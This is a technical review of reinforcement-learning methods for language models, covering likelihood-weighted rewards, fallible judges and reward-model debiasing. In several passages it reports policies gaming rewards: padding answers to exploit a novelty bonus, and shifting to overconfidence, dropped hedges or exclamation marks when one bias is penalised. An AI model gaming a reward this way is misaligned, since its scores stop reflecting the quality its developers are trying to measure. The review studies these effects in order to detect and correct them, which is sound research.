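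In the ablation, Dai and colleagues varied how the bonus fades. With a constant weight, average accuracy was 48.2%, no better than without the bonus. A linear decline gave 48.7%, a cosine-shaped one 49.7%, and an abrupt drop after a long period at full strength 50.6%. The bonus seems to help as a temporary aid to exploration, but may do as much harm as good if it is permanent. They also found that correct and wrong answers gradually became equally predictable to the policy under ordinary GRPO, while correct answers stayed more predictable than wrong ones with the bonus.

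*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) weights rollouts by entropy instead, dividing each rollout's average entropy by the batch average. Training on low-perplexity questions first speeds up learning but soon makes the policy explore too little, and the paper uses these weights to offset that. Entropy doesn't depend on which token the policy chose, so unlike perplexity, it can't single out an improbable choice.

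### Credit for rarer methods

An answer can be unlikely just because of its wording. Cao, Wen and Chen (2026), in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, instead weight correct answers by how rare their method of solution is within the group. Their code looks for 27 cues, such as modular arithmetic or a split into cases, and clusters correct answers with similar cues. It then multiplies each correct answer's advantage by

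N × (cluster size)^(−0.8) / (sum of the same power over all N correct answers)

Suppose seven correct answers form clusters of four, two and one. The multipliers for answers in these clusters are 0.67, 1.16 and 2.02, so the clusters' total credit is 2.7, 2.3 and 2.0, compared with 4, 2 and 1 under GRPO. The code then adds a constant to every multiplier to bring the lowest up to 1.05. This raises the average across the seven answers to 1.38, so correct answers as a whole gain weight relative to wrong ones.

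Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 problems and tested it on 90 AIME problems. It solved 52.2% of them within 256 samples, four more problems than with GRPO (47.8%). With two other random seeds, the gains were 3.4 and 2.3 points. With a single sample, the differences for the three seeds were +1.0, −0.1 and −0.5 points, so the benefit again appears only over many samples. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.4 points at 256 samples on AIME but lost 1.7 points at one sample on GSM8K.

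The ablation compares the area under the pass@N curve up to 128 samples, which is roughly an average success rate.

| Version | Area |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.6 |
| All correct advantages × 1.05 | 33.1 |
| Random clusters | 34.1 |
| Cue clusters, average multiplier held at 1 | 35.1 |
| Full method | 36.2 |

Random clusters produced about 40% of the gain, so a large part of it may have little to do with recognising methods. The individual steps are also small compared with the variation between runs. The GRPO run in the paper's main comparison scored 35.0, which is 2.4 points higher than the GRPO run in the ablation, even though both used the same seed.

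### Rewarding confidence instead

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CONFCLIP*, instead reward correct answers more when they are more likely. They reason that a hesitant correct answer may be a lucky guess, and that a confident mistake shows a serious misunderstanding. A correct answer earns s and a wrong one earns −s, where s is the geometric mean of the token probabilities (1 divided by the perplexity), limited to the range from 0.8 to 1. The next table compares the three likelihood-based rewards for answers with perplexities of 1.1 and 1.5. The unlikeliness values assume a group of five in which the two answers rank first and last.

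| Verdict and perplexity | Unlikeliness reward | Perplexity bonus, full weight | Confidence weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1.1 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| Correct, 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| Wrong, 1.1 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.91 |
| Wrong, 1.5 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.80 |

The perplexity bonus and confidence weighting both penalise predictable wrong answers more than unlikely ones, but they treat correct answers in opposite ways. Confidence weighting also improved on GRPO. On MATH, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 64.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 71.5% to 72.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. On GSM8K, it rose from 78.4% to 79.2% for the smaller model and from 82.3% to 85.2% for the larger one. Average accuracy on AIME rose from 1.8% to 5.2% for the smaller model but only from 6.3% to 6.5% for the larger one. If opposite treatments of correct answers both help, the shared treatment of wrong answers may account for much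 of the improvement, although the experiments used different models and training data and the gains are small.

The ablation removed the limits on s in runs that used GSPO, a method related to GRPO. Training collapsed within a few steps. The policy gave only wrong answers, with probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than in the other runs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to the comparison of answers within groups. Suppose one answer earns +0.9, three wrong ones earn −0.9, and a fifth, improbable wrong one earns −0.3. The mean is −0.42, so the improbable wrong answer gets a normalized advantage of +0.17. With the limits, its reward is −0.8 and its normalized advantage is −0.39.

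The limits do not help when every answer is wrong. If four answers earn −0.9 and a fifth, improbable one earns either −0.3 or −0.8, the advantages are −0.50 for the four and +2.00 for the fifth in both cases, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. The perplexity bonus has the same weakness. Its cap preserves the sign of the reward but not of the advantage, so in an all-wrong group the bonus reinforces the least likely answers unless the code skips such groups, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* does.

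### What a fallible judge changes

An exact checker makes it safe to favour improbable answers, because any answer that passes is right. A learned judge accepts some wrong answers, and most improbable answers to a hard question are wrong. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 unlikely answers, of which 20 are correct, and the judge rejects 95% of the wrong ones. Even if it accepts all 20 correct answers, 49 of the 69 answers it accepts (71%) are wrong. In the group of five above, if the accepted answer at rank 5 were wrong, the unlikeliness reward would raise its advantage from +1.22 to +1.44.

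The weights do help with the typical mistakes of a judge that prefers fluent answers. When such a judge accepts a fluent wrong answer, the unlikeliness reward and the perplexity bonus give it less credit than an accepted answer that is less predictable. When the judge rejects an unusual correct answer, the perplexity bonus reduces the penalty. Confidence weighting also reduces that penalty, but it gives accepted fluent mistakes the highest reward. Which effect matters more depends on how many of the unlikely answers the judge accepts are correct, which the developer can't learn from the judge's verdicts.

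All three rewards also use the policy's probabilities rather than the judge's. An answer in the judge's usual style could be unlikely under the policy, and the weights would then add to the judge's preference for it.

Graded scores can reward mistakes even without weights. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, point out that if a judge gives four wrong answers −2 and a fifth −1, the fifth beats the average and gets a positive advantage. They keep the group's baseline from falling below a threshold for correctness, which would also solve the all-wrong problem of the perplexity bonus. Models trained this way on programming did better on mathematics than GRPO-trained ones, and models trained this way on mathematics did better on programming. The threshold still relies on the judge's scores, so it doesn't help when the judge scores a wrong answer as correct.

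### A direct test with a reward model

One study has used the unlikeliness reward with a learned judge. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama chat models on 10,000 real user requests, using scores from the reward model Athene-RM-8B. They compared ordinary GRPO, GRPO with the unlikeliness reward, and their own method, Darling. Darling uses a trained classifier to identify rollouts that mean the same thing, then multiplies each rollout's score by the share of other rollouts that differ from it in meaning.

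GPT-4o judged the answers on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and the table shows these results as win rates in percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged creative writing on EQ-Bench, which gives an Elo rating. The last column counts answers with distinct meanings on NoveltyBench, a test of variety.

| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard v2 | Arena-Hard v1 | EQ-Bench | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
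| 8B, none | 31.9 | 7.1 | 30.9 | 636 | 5.28 |
| 8B, GRPO | 48.7 | 61.1 | 45.5 | 659 | 2.08 |
| 8B, unlikeliness | 45.6 | 59.5 | 46.2 | 724 | 3.53 |
| 8B, Darling | 55.2 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 905 | 5.49 |
| 70B, none | 44.6 | 17.7 | 64.9 | 737 | 2.95 |
| 70B, GRPO | 73.3 | 89.7 | 79.2 | 1261 | 2.31 |
| 70B, unlikeliness | 69.5 | 84.2 | 76.4 | 1346 | 3.15 |
| 70B, Darling | 80.4 | 91.2 | 85.7 | 1531 | 4.26 |

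Compared with GRPO, the unlikeliness reward lowered five of the six win rates by 1.6 to 5.5 points and raised the sixth by 0.7. But it restored much of the variety that GRPO had removed and improved both creative-writing ratings. This resembles the trade-off in theorem proving, where a single answer got slightly worse but a set of answers got better.

The study doesn't show whether the weights counteracted a fluency preference in the reward model, because Li and colleagues did not measure the correctness of these answers or their perplexity under the reward model. The benchmark judges are also language models, so a lower win rate could mean that the answers were worse or just less familiar to the judges. The formula is also a poor fit for reward models, whose scores have no natural zero. A weight of 0.8, meant to penalise a likely answer, lowers a score of 3 to 2.4 but raises a score of −2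 to −1.6.

Darling's higher win rates do not establish that it is better to reward differences in meaning than low probability, because Darling also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That change alone raised the 8B model's AlpacaEval score from 48.7 to 52.6 and its Arena-Hard v2 score from 61.1 to 68.1, which accounts for more than half of Darling's lead over GRPO on the first and nearly all of it on the second. The number of distinct answers rose only from 2.08 to 2.28. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to noise in the scores, which the division magnifies. In mathematics, where answers were checked exactly, omitting the division made almost no difference.

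Another of their ablations shows how a policy can exploit a bonus for unusual text. They replaced the classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appeared in no other rollout, and trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with an exact checker. Single-sample accuracy was 22.5%, against 23.4% for GRPO and 26.9% for Darling. The policy had learned to switch languages or to follow its final answer with remarks about how hard the problem was and what it had learned. The checker looked only at the final answer, so it ignored this padding, but a learned judge reads the whole text and might well reward the padding.

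## Correcting the reward instead of the advantage

Reweighting doesn't change an advantage's sign, but correcting the score can turn a positive advantage negative when the judge has accepted a wrong answer. Researchers have corrected scores after the reward model produces them, inside the network while it scores, and by changing how the reward model is trained. Most of this work targets length, formatting, hedging or flattery, which are easy to count or to add to an answer on purpose. Perplexity is just as easy to compute, but fluent answers are more often correct, so several of these methods would remove useful information along with the bias.

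### Subtracting what a surface feature predicts

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a reward is the sum of a calibrated reward and a bias that depends only on one measurable feature c, such as length:

reward = calibrated reward + bias(c)

The code estimates the bias by averaging the rewards at each length across a large set of answers that the reward model has already scored. It then subtracts the average for that length from each answer's reward. Suppose answers of about 1,000 characters average 2.0 and answers of about 2,000 characters average 2.6. A 2,000-character answer then ranks above a 1,000-character one only if its original reward was more than 0.6 higher. A more robust version fits a line through the rewards of answers of similar length, giving the closest lengths the most weight. The method needs no labels and calibrates 300,000 scores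 in 30 seconds on one processor.

Calibrating 33 reward models for length lowered the average absolute correlation between length and reward from 0.293 to 0.023 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. Accuracy rose by 3.1 points on average, and the largest loss was about 1 point. Subtracting a fixed 0.001 from the reward for each character raised accuracy by 2.2 points but lowered the correlation only to 0.209. Calibrating for the number of headings, lists and bold phrases instead of length raised accuracy by 1.9 points.

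Perplexity could replace length here, but the estimate would then assume that predictable and surprising answers are equally good on average. The faultless judge in the earlier example accepted 70% of predictable solutions and 40% of surprising ones. If acceptance scores 1 and rejection 0, calibration would subtract 0.3 more from predictable answers even though the judge is unbiased. Huang and colleagues suggest subtracting only part of the estimate when the assumption fails, but a developer can't tell from unlabelled scores which part is bias. With an answer key for the calibration set, the developer could fit score against perplexity separately for correct and wrong answers and remove only the trend within each group.

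Calibration also fits one curve to the answers to all questions, which is a weakness for GRPO because it compares only answers to the same question. If a reward model scores essays higher than one-line facts, the curve shows a bonus for length even if the model never favours the longer of two answers to the same question. Subtracting that bonus then biases the reward against longer answers to each question.

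Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found this problem when they applied the method to five reward models. On prompts from AlpacaEval, the average absolute correlation over all answers fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, the four newest models ended up with negative correlations, three of them further from zero than before. On GSM8K, the same four ended up with positive correlations that were larger than their original ones.

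### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues instead edit the reward model's final internal state, h. For length, they used the short and expanded correct solutions from their rewriting experiment. The average difference between the states for the expanded and short versions, scaled to unit length, gives a direction p. At scoring time the code subtracts the part of the state that lies along it:

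new h = h − (p · h) p

If a linear layer with weights w turns the state h into a score, the new score is the old one minus (p · h)(w · p). This is also a subtraction, but it measures length using the network's own representation. Both versions of each solution are correct and answer the same question, so differences in quality mostly cancel out of the direction p, a safeguard that calibration lacks.

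Removing the length direction cut the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 from 0.611 to 0.067 in the DeBERTa reward model. Average accuracy over the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, and it stayed at 70.1% when a hedging direction built in the same way was removed instead. Fein and colleagues report no meaningful loss, but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. After the hedging correction, all five models penalised hedged answers less and still scored the direct version higher for answers they had ranked correctly.

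The length correction also works within prompts, where calibration worked less well. With 64 candidate answers per prompt, it lowered the average absolute correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.007 on GSM8K. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate gave the right GSM8K answer 62.8% of the time, up from 62.1% without the correction.

The result does not extend to a model's particular style, the feature in this study closest to fluency. Fein and colleagues group style with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, among the biases that resist linear correction. In the experiment they describe for this group, which concerns sycophancy, removing a direction could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm. For style, they only argue that the signal is mixed with content and comes from several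 sources that vary with the prompt, so the case against a linear correction is weaker than for sycophancy.

Even a successful style correction might not remove a preference for fluency. The study measures style as an answer's log-likelihood per byte under one language model minus the median under a panel of others. Text that is predictable under every model scores about zero, so the measure mostly excludes a general preference for fluent text.

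### Resetting neurons while the model scores

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, look for individual neurons that track surface features. They ran 500 RewardBench examples through a reward model and correlated each neuron's activation with five features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. When scoring answers, they set the most strongly correlated neurons to their median values. Because these neurons then have the same value for every answer, they can't make one answer score higher than another.

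The method changed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and 0.085% in the larger FsfairX. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, rising from 88.96% to 89.13% for GRM and from 86.68% to 86.80% for FsfairX. To see whether length bias had shrunk, the researchers had both models choose the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the longer one fell from 54.9% to 51.7% for GRM but stayed about the same for FsfairX, at 63.2% before and 63.4% after.

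Neurons that track perplexity would be equally easy to find. But if sound solutions are more predictable, a neuron that responds to sound reasoning would also correlate with perplexity, and the code would reset it too. Using pairs of equally correct answers to choose the neurons, as Fein and colleagues did for their directions, would reduce this risk.

### Training the feature out

The remaining corrections change the reward model's weights. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, add a penalty for information about the biased feature. For each preference pair, a small classifier reads the difference between the two answers' internal states and predicts whether the preferred answer is the longer one. Training alternates between improving the classifier and updating the reward model, which has to predict the preference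 while giving the classifier as little as possible to work with. The penalty for one pair is

log q(the pair's own label) − average of log q(label) over all pairs in the batch

where q is the classifier's probability. If half the pairs carry each label and the classifier gives the right one a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.10. If the classifier can only guess, it is zero.

The correlation between length and reward on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of its answers, fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. The method did far better on a bias that the researchers planted. They added pairs, about 2% of the training data, that falsely marked bold text or lists as better. An ordinary reward model then preferred the bold version of an answer 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. With the penalty, these figures were 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%. Average accuracy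 over four parts of RewardBench rose from 84.5% to 88.7%, although accuracy on one part fell from 98.3% to 93.0%.

A fluency version would need only a label showing which answer has lower perplexity, but it would also penalise good judgement. If the better answer is more predictable in 70% of pairs, even a perfect verdict carries 0.12 bits of information about which answer is more predictable. Reducing that information to zero would require making some verdicts wrong.

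In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) change the training data instead. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to add it, then rewrote them again to remove it, so that both versions were the model's rewrites. People compared 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, a disagreement they call miscalibration.

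To correct this, the researchers took preference pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models to prefer the original winner to the edited answer. Miscalibration fell to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often the models and the people chose the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed.

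Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where miscalibration fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. For length it fell by only 3.4 points. This is encouraging for fluency, which, like vagueness and jargon, is a matter of wording that no simple count captures. Rewriting could also produce the pairs that a fluency correction needs, such as a fluent wrong solution and a correct one in awkward prose.

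### Over-correction

The rewritten pairs increased miscalibration from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before the correction, the reward models favored lists about as much as people did and sycophancy somewhat less. The training pairs always put the feature on the losing answer, so the models learned to penalize it instead of ignoring it. Fluency pairs built this way could teach a reward model to penalize good prose. A balanced set would also include pairs in which a fluent correct solution beats an awkward wrong one.

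In the newer reward models that penalise long correct solutions, removing the length direction also narrowed the reward gap between long and short correct solutions, by partly restoring the reward for long ones.

The right correction strength also differs between models. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models preferred a high-confidence label on answers the models had judged correctly. For one Skywork model, removing the confidence directions completely raised the rank correlation between the preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but subtracting 1.5 times as much lowered it to 0.01. For a model from the Allen Institute, half strength raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.33 and full strength lowered it to 0.10.

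RM-Bench makes over-correction easy to see. The better answer is the more stylish one in its Easy part and the less stylish one in its Hard part, so a model that ignored style would do equally well on both. The table gives the accuracies, in percent, that Shinoda and colleagues measured.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
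| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| GRM | Calibration for length | 69.5 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| GRM | Neuron reset | 86.2 | 47.6 | 68.6 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX | Calibration for length | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX | Neuron reset | 89.0 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

Calibration reduced GRM's accuracy gap between Easy and Hard from 41 points to less than 3. For FsfairX, accuracy on Easy went from 39 points above Hard to 20 points below it. Overall accuracy hardly changed in either case, because losses on Easy offset the gains on Hard. Average accuracy is therefore of little use for telling whether a correction has removed a bias or reversed it. The neuron reset avoided over-correction mainly because it changed very little.

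### Results after policy training

Several of these studies then trained policies, mostly with DPO on pairs that the corrected reward model labelled. The next table shows results from Shinoda and colleagues for Llama-3-8B. A stronger model compared the policy's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, and the length-controlled win rate adjusts for differences in length.

| Reward model | Correction | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Answer length |
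|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 37.5 | 47.5 | 2,193 |
| GRM | Length penalty | 44.5 | 40.2 | 1,571 |
| GRM | Calibration for length | 39.8 | 47.6 | 2,119 |
| GRM | Neuron reset | 41.9 | 50.1 | 2,201 |
| FsfairX | None | 37.8 | 49.7 | 2,368 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 44.0 | 46.9 | 1,881 |
| FsfairX | Calibration for length | 43.1 | 47.1 | 1,929 |
| FsfairX | Neuron reset | 39.5 | 51.2 | 2,345 |

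The length penalty raised the adjusted win rate and lowered the plain one. Resetting neurons raised both rates for this policy, though by less than 2 points with FsfairX. Since the reset had not reduced FsfairX's preference for length, that small gain must have another cause, possibly chance. When Huang and colleagues trained the same policy on labels from FsfairX, calibration raised the length-controlled win rate by 9.6 points (from 41.8 to 51.4), nearly twice the gain in the table.

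Huang and colleagues also averaged the policies' scores on eight standard benchmarks, which measure correctness better than win rates do. Llama-3-8B scored 62.7 before training, 60.5 after training on FsfairX's original scores and 61.9 after training on the calibrated ones. Calibration recovered about two-thirds of the loss, but the policy still scored lower than before training. In the worst of their four combinations, a Gemma policy fell from 63.7 to 55.3 with the original scores and to 58.3 with calibration.

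Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with PPO, the predecessor of GRPO. They report that its average score on nine benchmarks rose from 62.8 to 63.3 with an ordinary reward model and to 66.2 with their corrected one. About three-quarters of the improvement with the corrected reward model came from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. The ordinary reward model raised it to 49.0%. A plain length penalty lowered the nine-benchmark average to 61.4 and accuracy on GSM8K from 83.9% to 76.0%.

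### Bias substitution

A policy that can no longer gain reward from one feature may exploit another. In a small example from Shinoda and colleagues' results, Gemma policies trained on GRM's labels used an average of 0.50 exclamation marks per answer, but 0.66 when the labels came with a length penalty and 0.62 with calibration.

Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution and tested it directly with GRPO. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on the scores of a leading reward model from Skywork, minus a length penalty:

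reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

Training ran for 600 steps with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, using four random seeds for each setting. As λ rose, average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. Accuracy did not change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but it fell from 0.56 to 0.41 on TriviaQA, where the policy has to write the answer itself. The policy's stated confidence rose from an average of 0.80 to 0.84 and became a worse guide to whether the answer was right (AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.65). With λ at 0, accuracy and confidence stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused these changes.

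Hedging is a plausible mechanism. With λ at 8, a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.8 points, and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower anyway, so dropping hedges raises the reward in two ways. The fall in accuracy could have a different cause, since shorter answers leave less room to work out a fact before stating it. Prompting the starting model to answer equally briefly would show how much brevity alone reduces accuracy.

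The paper classifies corrections by what happens to the trained policy:

| True quality after the correction | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Over-correction | Harmful substitution |

Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and over-correction, even if it uses the true quality of every answer. They constructed four starting policies that each lead to a different one of these outcomes with the same reward model, correction and test data. This works because the best policy under a drift penalty depends on the starting policy's probabilities, which a fixed test set does not contain. Measuring true quality and the other features in the policy's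 own answers, before and after the correction, does distinguish the outcomes.

The paper surveys 30 published corrections and finds none with enough evidence to establish success in this sense. Studies of twelve report better policies but don't track the other features, and studies of five show true quality falling in at least one setting. The paper recommends testing a correction with at least two starting policies, either in short training runs or by having the reward model pick the best of many answers, and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. For a fluency correction, perplexity under the judge would also belong on that list. Even then, a policy could shift to a feature that nobody measured.

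### Evidence from outside the answer

Another approach gives the judge more information about correctness, so that wording has less influence on the score. Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *RLearner-LLM*, did this for explanations of multiple-choice questions in biology, medicine and law. A small entailment model estimates the probability that an explanation implies the correct option, and a language model, the verifier, rates the explanation from 1 to 5. In the simpler version, the combined score is

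½ × entailment + ½ × (rating − 1) / 4

An explanation that only restates the answer might get an entailment score of 0.95 and a rating of 1, for a total of 0.48. A fluent but empty explanation with an entailment score of 0.05 and a rating of 5 would get 0.53, and a sound one with 0.8 and 4 would get 0.78. The sound explanation has the highest total even though each of the others scores higher on one of the two signals.

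After DPO training on pairs chosen this way, entailment rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and subject, but part of the gain may reflect answers that suit the entailment model, which supplied both the training signal and the evaluation. On one set of biology questions, LLaMA-2-13B's score rose from 0.06 to 0.32, but training on the verifier's ratings alone raised it to 0.29. On the same questions, Qwen3-8B started at 0.196 and ended lower with every version: 0.142 with entailment alone, 0.137 with the verifier alone, 0.141 with the equal-weight score, and 0.186 with a variant that multiplies the two signals. These results give little support to the claim that the two signals have to work together.

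A reference answer is a more general source of evidence. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 prompted judges chose the better of two answers in five datasets with human verdicts. The judges agreed with people 72.3% of the time with a basic prompt and no reference, and 79.1% of the time with a reference written by GPT-4o and instructions for using it. The full gain required both the reference and the instructions. Agreement was 73.7% with the researchers' own prompt and no reference, and 74.0% when the reference was added to the basic prompt without detailed guidance.

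Weak judges gained the most. Llama-3-8B rose from 60.1% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.2% to 85.9%. The better prompt alone accounts for 12 of Llama-3-8B's 17.4 points. Judges that wrote their own reference before comparing the answers reached only 73.3%. They did much better on word problems, presumably because a final number is easier to match than an open-ended answer.

Shi and colleagues then used the reference-guided judges in training. DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for 60,000 prompts for about $40, and Llama-3-8B and a Qwen2.5-7B model first learned to imitate those references. Each model then judged its own answers and trained on the verdicts with DPO.

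| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Own verdicts, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Own verdicts with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Scores from a trained reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

When a model was trained on its own verdicts, references raised its scores by 2 to 6 points, which matched or slightly exceeded the results from a trained reward model. They helped considerably in coding and mathematics, but much less in creative tasks for the Qwen model. References from the weaker GPT-4o-mini still raised Llama's scores, by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard.

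These scores come from language-model judges, so they don't establish that the policies became more accurate or less dependent on fluent wording. A reference can also introduce a stylistic preference. The judge is prompted to rate how closely an answer matches the reference, and a wrong answer in DeepSeek-V3's style may look closer than a right one in plainer words. Giving the judge the same reference content in several styles would show whether its verdicts depend on the facts or on the phrasing.
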